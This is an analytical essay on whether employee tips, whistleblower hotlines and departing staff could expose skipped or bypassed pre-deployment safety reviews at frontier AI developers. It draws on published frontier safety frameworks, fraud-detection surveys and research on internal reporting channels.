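# Tips, hotlines and departing staff as detectors of bypassed AI safety reviews

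## Safety reviews, bypassed controls and the people who notice

A pre-deployment safety review consists of the tests, written assessment and approval that an AI developer's own rules require before it releases or uses a model. Developers usually publish these rules in a frontier safety framework, a document that lists the dangers they test for and what must happen before release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies with such a document.

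AI developers do much of their own safety policing. The company writes the rules, runs most of the tests and decides whether to release the model. A rival's launch or a fixed release date can tempt people to skip a review, stop it halfway or go ahead without approval. Customers would probably not notice, since the model works the same either way. Business fraud is similarly hard to see, and tips uncover it more often than internal audits do. Whether the same is true at AI developers depends a good deal on who takes part in a safety review and what traces it leaves.

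### What a review consists of

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a good example because it names the steps and the people in some detail. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published this version in April 2025 and was still applying it to a new model in September 2026, according to its *Path to Astra*. The details may change, because a few weeks earlier OpenAI had announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would rework the framework to cover training as well as deployment.

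The framework covers only harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of AI ability that could lead to such harms: biological and chemical work, hacking, and speeding up AI research. Each has a "High" threshold, where a model makes existing dangers significantly worse, and a "Critical" threshold, where it introduces a new kind of danger.

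1. Someone works out whether the launch falls under the rules. Every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release does. So do some AI agents that only staff will use, and existing models on new terms, for instance when customers get to retrain them. In doubtful cases the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, decides.
2. Staff run automated tests. Each test has a score, fixed in advance, that signals the model may have reached a threshold. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, because they want to know what a determined misuser could get out of it.
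3. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the advisory group. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for a "deep dive", such as an attack on the model by human experts or a laboratory study.
4. For a model over a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It covers the ways the harm could come about, the safeguards against each, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards too weak and propose changes.
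5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, takes the final decision. A committee of the board oversees the process, and the board may reverse the outcome.

This process should leave a fair amount of documentation. OpenAI commits to recording the reports that go to the advisory group, along with the group's decision and reasoning, and to publishing an account of the testing for major launches. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet Californian and European law, adds to these records a written justification for accepting any remaining risk, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

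Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes the Risk Report a central document. The report covers the safety of the company's models at the time of publication and weighs their risks against their benefits. The policy also contains safety goals that Anthropic explicitly describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. Missing such a target is not the same as skipping a required step, so anyone who alleges a skipped review has to first establish what the company had committed to do.

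### Bypass, override and release against advice

A control is a required step meant to prevent or catch a failure, such as a safety review that staff must finish before release. A bypass means going ahead when the required review was skipped, left unfinished, or not approved by the person entitled to approve it. Management override is a bypass carried out or ordered by someone senior enough to set the control aside.

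A company can make a bad release decision without bypassing its safety review. Suppose the advisory group finds the safeguards too weak, and the chief executive reads the finding, writes down why the company will accept the risk, and releases the model anyway. Critics may call this reckless, and may argue that it breaks OpenAI's rule that a High-capability model must have sufficient safeguards before release. But the review took place, and the person with authority to decide did so on the record, so the dispute is about judgment. If the chief executive had instead ordered the launch while the tests were still running, and no report ever reached the group, that would be management override, even if the model turned out to be harmless.

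Some launches under OpenAI's framework could fall between these two cases. The framework allows the leadership to "make decisions without the SAG's participation" (the SAG is the advisory group) and gives the group no power to "filibuster". This may only stop the group from blocking a launch by stalling, or it may let the leadership leave the group out altogether. An insider could therefore report truthfully that the safety group never signed off on a launch, even though the rules permitted it. The clause does not waive the Capabilities Report or the tests that every covered model must undergo, so the firmest allegation of a bypass at OpenAI would concern tests that nobody ran or a report that nobody submitted. A complaint that the review was rushed is harder to prove, because the framework sets no minimum time for testing.

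Other companies have this problem too. Across the twelve frameworks, Stelling and colleagues often could not tell who held the final decision or a veto, and they found steps as serious as pausing development qualified by phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". It can be hard to show that anyone broke rules this vague.

### Why the paperwork can miss a missing review

The obvious way to find out whether a review took place is to ask for the file. In many companies, internal audit does this. It is a unit that tests whether controls work, reports to the board and is independent of the managers it examines. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues that AI developers should have such a unit, partly because it could serve as a contact point for whistleblowers, but concedes that senior management can capture it. Stelling and colleagues gave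 seven of the twelve developers they studied a score of zero for internal audit involvement, but they graded published documents, and a company may have auditors its framework doesn't mention.

Even an honest and competent auditor has trouble detecting a skipped review. Auditors commonly take a sample of review files and check each one for the required tests and signatures. If a company skipped the review for one of twenty launches that needed one, an auditor could read all nineteen files, find every signature in place and report a perfect record, because the twentieth launch has no file. Checking the files against a list of launches would reveal the gap, but only if the list is complete, and whoever decided that an upgrade was too small to need a review may also have left it off the list.

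Management override makes the problem worse because a person who can set a control aside can often shape its record too. OpenAI's leadership appoints the advisory group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. A chief executive who wanted the record tidied afterwards, or an opinion that no review was due, would therefore be asking appointees for it, though this is not evidence that anyone has tampered with anything. Anthropic's recommendations for companies whose AI can automate research include the chief executive among the insiders whom internal controls should prevent from getting round the rules on using models.

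A complete file can also mislead. The tests may have run on an earlier version of the model, or for two days when the testers had asked for two weeks, and the report may not mention it.

Automatic logs are better evidence than reports. Testing a large model takes computing time, and the systems that run the tests can automatically record when each job started and which version of the model it used. Anthropic plans to centralise logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for, among other things, worrying behaviour by insiders. An auditor could use logs like these to check whether the tests ran, but would still need a reason to look at one launch among many. A tip is perhaps most useful for providing that reason.

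Outsiders have much less information. OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise what it publishes. Models that a company uses only in-house may have no launch to prompt questions, and Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, describe outside oversight of these models as limited. They want developers to disclose more about them, partly so that others can check later conduct against the record. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. If that becomes a rule, people could skip a required review months before the public hears of the model.

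### Who would know

A review that leaves no file may still leave witnesses. At a developer organised like OpenAI they would include:

- Evaluators, who run the tests. They would know that a test never ran, or that it ran on a different version of the model from the one customers received. What the leadership did with the results afterwards may be invisible to them.
- The people who write the Capabilities and Safeguards Reports. They would see gaps in the data, and any pressure on the wording, such as a request to drop the paragraph on limitations.
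- Members of the advisory group, who would notice a launch for which no report had reached them. They also know what advice they gave.
- Launch managers. They keep the schedule, so they would see an approval marked as done with no name behind it, or a release date that stayed put while the tests overran. They may have no idea whether the missing tests mattered.
- Lawyers and compliance staff. OpenAI's governance framework provides for continuing legal and compliance reviews, and someone doing one could spot a risk justification that is missing or bears a date after the release. Lawyers owe their client confidentiality, though, which limits what they can pass on.
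- Board members, who mostly see what management brings them. OpenAI's board committee can demand reports, but it has to think of asking.
- Outside testers, who would see their access end early or the model change after they had finished. If nobody hired them, that proves little, because OpenAI promises independent evaluation only where it thinks a launch warrants deeper testing and where such testing is available and feasible.

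Anthropic has another group of possible witnesses. The company says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders who help choose the company's board, has been able to request external review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers.

People without a formal part in the review may also be able to notice that it was bypassed. Any OpenAI employee may ask for a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation. If an employee asks about a launch and receives nothing, that could be a sign of a bypassed review, but it could also mean that the results were sensitive, since the company limits what it shares in such cases.

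Most of these people know only part of what happened. An evaluator who knows that the tests did not run has to guess why, and the reason may be innocent. For example, OpenAI's rules let a launch rely on an existing Safeguards Report if that report already covers the risks, and smaller models derived from a model that stayed below the High threshold ordinarily need no extra safety measures. A sincere and well-placed insider can therefore be wrong about whether a bypass happened. Board members may know exactly who approved a launch but not that the tests behind the approval were incomplete.

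### From knowledge to a finding

A tip is information about possible wrongdoing that someone inside or outside the organisation volunteers by any route. A hotline is a formal channel for tips by telephone, email or web form, and is often open to anonymous reports. A whistleblower is an insider who reports suspected wrongdoing to someone inside or outside the organisation who can act on it. An outside tester who writes to a regulator has given a tip but is not a whistleblower in this sense. An exit statement is a departing or former employee's public explanation of why they left or what they saw. It may contain a precise tip or only a reason for leaving.

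For a skipped review to end as an established fact by way of a person, five things have to happen.

1. Someone knows. It takes more than seeing that a test did not run. The person also has to realise that a rule required it, and an engineer who has never read the framework may think nothing of the gap.
2. That person decides to speak, in spite of whatever it may cost at work, and in spite of doubts about having only part of the story.
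3. They find a channel that they trust and may lawfully use. OpenAI invites employees to report possible breaches of its framework under an internal policy on raising concerns. Other routes lead to the board, a regulator, a journalist or the public.
4. Someone with the power to act hears them, which means understanding that the message concerns a missing control and is more than a general grievance about the company's priorities.
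5. Somebody tests the claim against files, logs and other witnesses, and reaches a conclusion.

Losses add up quickly along a chain like this. As an invented example, if each of the five steps succeeded 70% of the time once the previous one had succeeded, about one skipped review in six would lead to a finding (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). A perfect hotline that made the third step certain would raise this only to about one in four. At rates like these, an outsider cannot tell from a lack of findings whether a developer skipped nothing or its staff saw a bypass and kept quiet.

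## What the fraud surveys measure and how far they apply to AI developers

The evidence that tips expose more fraud than audits comes mainly from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators that has published surveys of their cases since 1996. In the newest edition, *Occupational Fraud 2026*, tips first revealed 43% of the frauds, compared with 15% for internal audit and 13% for management review, in which managers check their staff's work. Employees gave 55% of the tips.

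The survey covers occupational fraud, in which people enrich themselves by misusing their employer's money or property. Nine in ten cases involved the theft or misuse of assets, for example through false invoices, and nearly half involved corruption. Only 6% involved falsified accounts. The median loss was $104,000.

ACFE collected the cases through an online questionnaire, open from July to September 2025, for people who hold its fraud examiner qualification. Each respondent described the largest occupational fraud they had investigated since January 2024. The investigation had to be complete, and the respondent had to be reasonably sure who had committed the fraud. Of the 10,276 responses, 2,402 were usable.

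### Tips in earlier editions

Tips have been the most common means of detection in every edition, though the early reports counted differently. ACFE's *Report to the Nation* (1996) gives no percentages for detection, but attributes most of the cases to tips and complaints from fellow employees and relatively few to routine audits. For ACFE's *2002 Report to the Nation on Occupational Fraud and Abuse* (2002), 532 investigators reported how the fraud was detected, and some named more than one method. Employees' tips played a part in 26.3% of these cases, customers' tips in 8.6%, anonymous tips in 6.2% and suppliers' tips in 5.1%, for a total of about 46%.

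The 2006 shares in the table come from a summary in the Journal of Accountancy and include cases detected by several methods. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024) reports a tip share of 43%, and the share was still 43% in 2026.

| Edition | Cases | Found by tips | Found by internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 2,608 | Most | Relatively few (routine audits) |
| 2002 | 663 | 46% | 19% |
| 2006 | 1,134 | 34% | 20% |
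| 2024 | 1,921 | 43% | 14% |
| 2026 | 2,402 | 43% | 15% |

The 2008 edition of ACFE's *Report to the Nation on Occupational Fraud and Abuse* attributed 46% of fraud detections to tips, twelve points more than two years earlier. A change in the questionnaire or in the mix of respondents seems a more likely cause than a large increase in people's willingness to report fraud, so small movements between editions don't mean much.

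The lead of tips over internal audit also depends on how the detection methods are grouped. ACFE treats tips from employees, customers, suppliers and strangers as one method, but splits an organisation's own checks into several. In 2026 tips found about 43% of the frauds, far more than internal audit did, but internal audit, management review, document examination, account reconciliation, automated monitoring and surveillance together also found about 43%.

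### A share of the frauds that someone found

The 43% is a share of the frauds that came to light. Calculating the chance that a tip will expose any particular fraud would also require the number of frauds nobody found, which a survey of completed investigations can't measure.

Suppose employees commit 1,000 frauds and their employers find 400 of them. If tips account for 43% of the discoveries and internal audit for 15%, then employers found 172 frauds through tips and 60 through internal audit. Those are about 17% and 6% of all the frauds, and 600 frauds remain hidden.

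The share of discoveries that come from tips can also rise when the number of tips stays the same. If the employers closed their audit departments, and the 60 frauds that auditors would have found stayed hidden, tips would account for 172 of 340 discoveries, or 51%. Similarly, at an AI developer where nobody audits the safety reviews, tips could account for every discovered bypass but expose only a few of the bypasses that occur.

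The surveys don't show how reliable tips are. ACFE started from confirmed frauds and asked how each was detected, so its data would leave out false accusations and true ones that the investigator couldn't confirm.

### Which frauds reach the survey

Asking for each investigator's largest case probably overstates how often tips expose typical frauds, many of which are small. In ACFE's *Report to the Nation* (2006), tips exposed 44% of the frauds that cost at least a million dollars, compared with 34% of all frauds. Requiring respondents to know who committed the fraud could have the same effect, because a tip may name the culprit while an audit may reveal only that money is missing.

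The respondents' jobs could also skew the results, but it is hard to say in which direction. In 2026, 39% of respondents were fraud examiners or investigators and 22% were internal auditors. Someone whose job is to follow up hotline reports will mostly have cases that began with a tip. An internal auditor may be inclined to credit the audit department.

Tips and audits also overlap. ACFE found that some whistleblowers report to internal auditors. If a clerk mentions an odd invoice to an auditor, who then pulls the file and finds forty more, one investigator might record this as a tip and another as an audit. The same ambiguity arises when a routine audit prompts someone who had kept quiet to talk. The published shares depend on how each investigator classified cases like these.

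Tips exposed 36% of the frauds in the United States and Canada, but 54% in Latin America and the Caribbean. The lower figure is presumably the better comparison for American AI developers.

Finally, the 2026 figures don't agree with one another. The case counts in a table of losses by detection method add up to 1,044, of which 341 (33%) began with a tip and 162 (16%) with an internal audit. Tips therefore lead by about two to one in this table, compared with nearly three to one in the headline chart. The table has no row for "other" methods, but leaving those out should have raised the tip share slightly. With this many cases, the ten-point gap in tip share between the table and the chart is also too large to be chance.

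The median losses also differ. The table gives a median of $138,000 for frauds detected by a tip, which matches none of the medians in a separate chart of losses by detection method. The table seems to cover a different subset of cases, and ACFE does not explain which. Tips rank first in both versions, but the size of their lead is less certain than the headline suggests.

### Override, speed and hotlines

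ACFE also asked investigators to name the main weakness in the victim's controls. They chose a lack of controls in 33% of cases and an override of existing controls in 19%. "Override" here evidently covers junior staff getting round a rule as well as management override, because it was the main weakness in about a fifth of frauds whether the culprit was an ordinary employee, a manager or an executive. The answers also seem to depend a good deal on the wording of the question. In 2002, when ACFE offered different options, investigators judged that people had ignored adequate controls in 40% of cases.

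Frauds by owners and executives ran for a median of 23 months before detection, compared with 14 months for managers and 8 for other employees. The median loss was $475,000 for frauds by owners and executives and $50,000 for those by employees. Employers dismissed 75% of the employees but only 52% of the owners and executives, and 12% of the owners and executives received no punishment. People may hesitate to report a boss, or bosses may be better placed to hide what they do. The survey data can't separate these explanations, but both give reason to doubt that staff would quickly report a safety review that the leadership set aside.

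Frauds exposed by tips had run for a median of 12 months, the same as those found by internal audit. The median was shorter for frauds found by account reconciliation (8 months), automated monitoring (7) and surveillance (6). This doesn't mean that surveillance would have caught the tipped-off frauds sooner, because different methods catch different frauds. Surveillance is good for catching someone who takes cash from a till, but much less useful against a manager who takes bribes from a supplier.

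Frauds at organisations with a hotline or another formal reporting channel caused a median loss of $100,000 and lasted a median of 11 months, compared with $150,000 and 17 months at organisations without one. Hotlines may explain part of the difference, but organisations that have them also differ in other ways. In the survey, 85% of organisations with at least 100 employees had a hotline, compared with 24% of smaller ones, and the larger organisations were also more likely to have each of the other controls ACFE asked about. Whistleblowers now use the telephone for fewer of their tips through formal channels (23%) than email (34%) or web forms (46%).

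The evidence that training produces more tips is weaker. Among employees whose tips exposed a fraud, 71% had received fraud awareness training and 29% had not, from which ACFE concludes that training makes employees more than twice as likely to submit such a tip. But 67% of all the victim organisations trained their employees, so roughly 67% of the tipsters would have had training even if it made no difference. Adjusting for this, trained employees were about 1.2 times as likely to submit such a tip (71/67 divided by 29/33). The adjustment is rough because the 67% counts organisations, not employees. An AI developer may still have good reasons to train staff to recognise a missing review, but this comparison is poor evidence that training would double the number of useful tips.

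### Frauds that benefit the company

Most of these cases are thefts from the employer. A skipped safety review is in some ways more like a company misleading its investors, because the company's leaders may benefit for a while. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010) looked at who exposes that kind of fraud.

The researchers started with 2,171 lawsuits that shareholders filed in American federal courts between 1996 and 2004. They kept those against American companies with at least $750 million in assets, and removed suits that courts had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million, along with a few other groups. This left 216 cases, including Enron and WorldCom. These are alleged frauds, because such suits almost always settle without an admission of wrongdoing. For each case, the researchers used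 about 800 news articles to identify who had initiated the exposure. A research assistant and at least one of the researchers classified every case independently.

In about 30% of the cases the company revealed the problem itself, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. The results for the other 152 look quite different from those of the fraud examiners' survey:

- Employees exposed 17%.
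- Short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5%.
- The media and industry regulators exposed 13% each.
- Auditors exposed 10.5%.
- The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, exposed about 7%.

Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed more frauds than any other group, but not by much. In the 2026 survey, tips led to 43% of discoveries and employees gave 55% of those tips, so employee tips accounted for roughly 24% of all discoveries. The two results are closer than the headline figures suggest. However, the survey records how an investigator first learned of a fraud, often inside the organisation, while Dyck and colleagues traced how a fraud became public.

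The 17% could be too low, since a journalist or short seller may have had a secret source inside the company. The researchers didn't automatically credit the person the press called the whistleblower. They attributed the exposure of Enron to the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, rather than to Sherron Watkins, the employee most people associate with it, because they judged that the newspaper had started the chain of events.

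Money seems to have persuaded some employees to speak. The US False Claims Act entitles people who report fraud against the government to between 15% and 30% of the money the government recovers. In health care, where the government pays a large part of the bills, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Successful claimants in the sample received $46.7 million on average.

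Without a reward of that kind, many employees had more to lose than to gain by speaking up. In 45% of the employee cases, the whistleblowers did not identify themselves. Of those who gave their names, 82% alleged that the company had fired them, pushed them out or substantially changed their duties. Dyck and colleagues point out that such figures probably understate the risk of speaking up, because employees who expected the worst would have kept quiet and so would not appear in the data.

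Auditors also had a reason to stay silent, since half of those who exposed a fraud lost the client within the year, compared with about 15% of those who had audited a fraudulent company and exposed nothing. But after a new auditing standard in October 2002 gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud, their share of exposures rose from 6% to 24%. Enron's collapse had put them under pressure at the same time, so the standard may not explain the whole increase. Still, auditors' low share in older data may partly reflect what people expected of them then. An AI developer that told its auditors to look for skipped reviews might get better results than the fraud figures suggest.

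### How much fraud stays hidden

All the figures so far cover only detected frauds. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many go undetected by using the fall of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that audited about a fifth of large American public companies, including Enron. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors. Journalists, investors and short sellers also had reason to examine these companies closely. If the companies had been no more dishonest than others, any extra fraud that surfaced among them would show how much fraud ordinary scrutiny had missed.

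Let F be the proportion of companies committing fraud before the scandal, d the chance that ordinary scrutiny exposes a fraud, and D the chance that the intense scrutiny of Andersen's former clients does. Frauds come to light at a rate of F × d among ordinary companies and F × D among the former clients. Dividing the first rate by the second cancels F, which nobody can observe, and leaves d/D. Since D is at most 1, d is at most d/D. For example, if frauds surfaced at 2% of ordinary companies and 6% of the former clients, ordinary scrutiny would have caught at most a third of frauds.

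The actual result was also about a third. Dyck and colleagues' best estimate was 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45, and their four measures of misconduct gave ratios between 0.29 and 0.52. They concluded that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year and that most of it goes undetected.

The method assumes that Andersen's clients were typical before the scandal. If they had cheated more than other companies, it would make ordinary scrutiny look worse than it was. In support of the assumption, the researchers cite earlier studies that found Andersen's clients had no more accounting corrections than comparable companies and performed no differently.

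If only a third of frauds came to light and tips accounted for 43% of those, tips would catch about 14% of all frauds. This is only a rough illustration, because the two figures come from different kinds of fraud, one that hurts employers and one that mostly hurts shareholders. But it suggests that the 17% in the invented example is not unreasonably pessimistic.

### Carrying the finding over to AI developers

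Fraud and skipped safety reviews probably differ most in who suffers from them. A company usually wants to know if its accountant is stealing from it. But a company that skips a review may gain in the short term by releasing a model before a rival, and the managers who receive the tip may have approved the shortcut themselves. Among fraud whistleblowers who went to a person instead of a formal channel, ACFE found that 32% first told their direct supervisor. Telling a supervisor who is equally shocked works well, but it works badly when the supervisor is the one trying to meet the launch date.

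Corporate fraud cases show that employees sometimes speak up even when their leaders benefit from the fraud. The 17% that Dyck and colleagues found for employees is therefore a better starting point than 43% for safety reviews that senior managers bypass, although both figures are only shares of known cases.

AI developers would also lose most of the tips that come from outside. In the 2026 survey, outsiders gave about a third of all tips, with 21% from customers and 11% from suppliers. A customer can notice a double charge, and a supplier can notice that a rival keeps winning contracts it shouldn't. But apart from the occasional outside tester, nobody outside an AI company can see whether a safety test ran. In the example with 1,000 frauds, losing the outsiders' tips would reduce the number of frauds exposed by tips from 172 to about 114, or from 17% to 11%.

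Insiders at AI developers have less legal reason to speak up than employees who see fraud. Stealing from an employer is a crime almost everywhere, but skipping a safety review may break no law. Dyck and colleagues suggest that for many employees the main benefit of reporting fraud was avoiding legal liability for their own part in it. An evaluator who stays quiet about a lawfully skipped review doesn't face that liability, and usually can't expect a reward for reporting it either. Some omissions may breach Californian or European law, but an engineer can't be expected to know which ones.

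According to ACFE, 84% of fraudsters also showed at least one warning sign, and 39% were living beyond their means. But someone who cancels a safety test doesn't suddenly have more money to spend, and there is no shortfall in the accounts to make a colleague suspicious.

However, a skipped review is likely to have far more innocent witnesses than a fraud. In 51% of the fraud cases, the culprit acted alone and had strong reason to hide the fraud from colleagues. In the rest, at least some of the people who knew were accomplices. A safety review involves staff in several roles. If someone above them cancels it, they find out through their work, and most of them have done nothing wrong. In the study of corporate fraud, groups with access to inside information were 15 percentage points more likely to expose a case, though this advantage disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to the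 largest frauds. Having more witnesses should make it more likely that one of them speaks up, unless each assumes that somebody else will.

Many of these witnesses may also care about the rule. People who test AI models for dangerous abilities have often chosen the work because they worry about those dangers, whereas few employees feel strongly about an expenses policy. This concern could make up for some of the missing legal and financial motives. One of the corporate frauds is a loose precedent. Dyck and colleagues cite Northeast Utilities, an American energy company, as an example of how an employee trying to maintain safety standards can come up against misconduct by management.

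If tips about skipped reviews took as long as tips about fraud, the typical tip would arrive a year after the review was skipped, when the company may already have replaced the model. But fraud begins in secret, and colleagues may need months to notice it. The people who were supposed to run a safety test know immediately that they didn't, perhaps days before the launch. A prompt tip could still stop the release, which would make it far more useful than one that only helps establish what happened.

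A tip is also more useful where nothing else would have found the problem. In the 2026 survey, 80% of the victim organisations had an internal audit department, but most of the AI developers' frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded showed no sign of one. Without auditors, a tip is less likely to repeat what the company would have found out anyway, but it is also more likely to produce no result. ACFE accepted only fraud cases that an investigator had completed, whereas an AI developer may have nobody independent to do that work.

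The net effect of these differences probably depends on who skipped the review. If a team cut its tests short to meet a deadline and hid this from the company's leaders, the leaders would have good reason to want to know, as the victims of ordinary fraud do, and plenty of colleagues could tell them. Tips might then do better than the 17% in the example. If the chief executive ordered the launch, the closest comparison is with executives' frauds, which lasted almost two years, and a tip would probably have to reach the board or someone outside the company to have any effect. In both cases, people will probably reveal most of the bypasses that become known, if only because few developers seem to have auditors looking for them.

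## Hotlines and internal reporting channels, from report to finding

A hotline only collects reports. Someone then has to read each one, decide whether it needs an investigation, choose an investigator and act on the result. In most companies, the people who handle reports work for the executives. This matters a great deal when a report is about the chief executive, though hardly at all when it is about a dishonest clerk.

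Suppose an evaluator at an AI developer learns that a senior executive released a model before the required tests had finished, and decides to report it internally. The report can fail at several points before anyone reaches a conclusion.

### Getting the report in

The evaluator needs a reporting channel that works, and many companies' channels don't. Soltes (2020), in *Paper Versus Practice*, tested this by sending enquiries about possible misconduct to nearly 250 American companies. An earlier draft, *The Difficulty of Being Good* (2018), describes the method in more detail. Soltes drew the companies at random from two stock indices of large and medium-sized firms and wrote four enquiries, about bribery, manipulated accounts, harassment and discrimination. Each company received them in random order over two months, by web form or email. Soltes also tried the hotline numbers and web links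 that the companies advertised.

One company in five had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected number, an email address that bounced or a link to the wrong page. One "anonymous" email hotline accepted messages only from the company's own email accounts. At another company, the person who answered the phone told Soltes it was a wrong number, then used caller ID to call back and offer to take an "anonymous" report. The true share may be higher, because 19 companies could not be tested, some because they kept the contact details behind a staff login.

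Surprisingly, broken channels were more common at companies whose characteristics predicted strong accounting controls. Soltes suggests that fewer people may use the hotline at such companies. If so, a hotline can stay broken for years because nobody tries it. This could easily happen at a young AI developer with a few hundred staff.

About 10% of the companies failed to respond in a timely manner, fewer than you would expect from hotlines' reputation for existing only for show. But the test covered only the first contact. Soltes asked for advice about hypothetical situations, partly to avoid triggering costly investigations, so the results don't show how companies handle a serious accusation.

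### Staying anonymous and staying in touch

Many people will report only if they can stay anonymous. NAVEX sells reporting systems, and its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) draws on 2.37 million reports that 4,052 customer organisations received in 2025. At the median organisation, 55% of reports were anonymous. Safecall (2026), another provider, reports 56% for its customers.

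An anonymous report is much more useful if the investigator can ask the reporter questions. Web systems usually give the reporter a password, so that they can log in later, read messages and reply without revealing who they are. But NAVEX found that at the median organisation, reporters returned to only 31% of anonymous reports. If our evaluator forgets to say which version of the model the testers used and never logs in again, the investigation may end there.

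Organisations confirmed about half of the reports from people who gave their names and about a third of anonymous ones. Investigators can ask a named person more questions, though people with strong evidence may also be more willing to give their names.

In Soltes's sample, 13% of companies explicitly discouraged anonymous reports in their codes of conduct, for instance by warning that they might not be able to investigate them properly. These companies tended to have more recent regulatory violations and a higher predicted risk of weak accounting controls. They may want reports that are easier to investigate, but discouraging anonymity could silence people at the companies where there is most to report.

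At an AI developer, withholding a reporter's name may not be enough to keep them anonymous. If only four people knew that a test had stopped early, an executive who reads the report can probably guess who wrote it. More detail makes a report easier to check but also makes its author easier to identify, so it matters who can open the report.

### Sorting the reports

Next, someone triages the report, deciding how serious it is and who should handle it. Most reports have nothing to do with safety. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, examined nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 listed American companies. About 55% concerned personnel matters such as discrimination and harassment. Only 0.7% concerned accounting, although American law required these channels for accounting complaints.

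A report about a skipped safety review could therefore reach someone who mostly deals with disputes between colleagues. If an evaluator reports that a manager told the team to stop testing, the recipient may file it as a quarrel with the manager and pass it to human resources. Of NAVEX's 24 categories, the closest to a skipped safety review is "product quality and safety", which made up 0.69% of reports in 2025.

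Even people who understand a report may disagree about it. In one of Soltes's enquiries, a city councillor had asked to use the company's car park for a child's school, and the writer worried that the councillor might later vote on planning decisions affecting the company. Most companies asked for more information, but 46 gave a definite answer at once. Given the same facts, 52% of those approved the request and 47% rejected it. Whether an upgraded model needs a new safety review is at least as open to interpretation, and an executive who wants the matter dropped needs only one person to decide that no rule applied.

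### Choosing an investigator

The investigator should not answer to the person under investigation. Australia's corporate regulator, ASIC (2025), asked 134 companies who investigates their whistleblowers' reports. Forty-two named human resources, 28 named a dedicated officer or team, and 23 named the legal department. Only three named internal audit, which Schuett recommends as a contact point for whistleblowers at AI developers.

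A human resources manager can fairly investigate an employee in another department, but may struggle to investigate the chief executive. Pari Center's *About That Confidential Employee Hotline* lists ways in which senior people derail investigations. A chief executive or finance chief may order the head of compliance to drop the case. A manager with a stake in the result may call the investigator. A board member may pass the case to the company's top lawyer without realising that the lawyer has a conflict of interest. At an AI developer, that lawyer might have advised that the launch under investigation needed no review.

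More than 90% of the companies in Soltes's sample used an outside provider to run their hotline, but that doesn't make the investigation independent. The provider usually records the report and sends it to the company, where executives may still control how it is handled. It would be safer for any report that names a senior executive to go automatically to a board member with no management job, who could then hire outside investigators.

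Around a third of the companies in ASIC's survey outsourced at least some investigations. After allowing for company size, ASIC found no significant difference between these companies and the others in how often they confirmed reports. Their investigations took 62 days on average, compared with 40 at the other companies. Outside investigators may therefore add little in routine cases. The survey collected no details of individual cases, so it can't show how much they help when the accused runs the company.

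### Investigating and reaching a finding

Some companies fail to follow up properly on the reports they receive. Before 2014, the hotline at ADT, a security systems company, received more than 100 fraud allegations a year that nobody investigated properly, according to an ADT forensic audit manager in *Fraud Magazine*. Soltes writes that more than seven calls going back two years had pointed to one theft scheme. The scheme cost the company over $100,000, and acting on the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000.

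ADT failed to act even though it was the victim of that scheme. Wells Fargo, the American bank whose staff created fraudulent customer accounts, is a closer parallel to a skipped safety review. According to Soltes, the bank's officers received numerous hotline reports about the accounts and did not follow up on them.

Investigations can also take too long to be useful. In 2025 the median case in NAVEX's data took 28 days to close, up from 21 a year earlier, and the Australian companies reported an average of 49 days. If our evaluator reports a cancelled test a week before the launch, an investigation that takes this long will end after customers have the model. A channel for safety concerns therefore needs someone who can delay a release while the investigator checks the main facts.

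Rushing investigations may not help. In ASIC's survey, companies whose investigations took less than three weeks on average confirmed 15% of reports, while slower companies confirmed between 26% and 33%. But only four companies were in the faster group, and they may have received weaker reports.

The substantiation rate is the share of investigated reports that turn out to be wholly or partly true. It was 44% at the median organisation in NAVEX's data and averaged 24% in ASIC's survey, but the two figures cover different sets of reports. ASIC counted only reports that qualified for legal protection, about 39% of those the companies received. NAVEX counted all kinds of allegations but excluded any that lacked enough information for a decision. If an organisation receives 100 allegations, sets aside 20 for lack of information and confirms 35 of the other 80, its rate is 44% by NAVEX's method,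 but 35% if all allegations are counted.

The rate also depends a good deal on the type of report:

| Reports in NAVEX's 2025 data | Substantiated |
|---|---|
| Misuse of company assets | 74% |
| Product quality and safety | 69% |
| Accounting and auditing | 46% |
| Discrimination | 32% |
| Retaliation | 16% |

The high rate for product quality and safety is mildly encouraging for reports about skipped reviews. People who report a faulty product can often point to something physical or to a failed test, and an evaluator may likewise have a missing test log to point to. But most of the product reports presumably came from hospitals, factories and shops, and few probably accused top executives.

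An unconfirmed report may still be true. The low confirmation rate for retaliation reports, for example, could mean that many people wrongly blame a bad appraisal on an earlier report. It could also mean that retaliation is hard to prove, since a manager can usually give another reason for a demotion, or that companies dislike ruling against themselves. An AI developer could similarly find "no breach" of a safety framework because the rule was vague, even if everything the evaluator wrote was true.

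### Telling the reporter and the board

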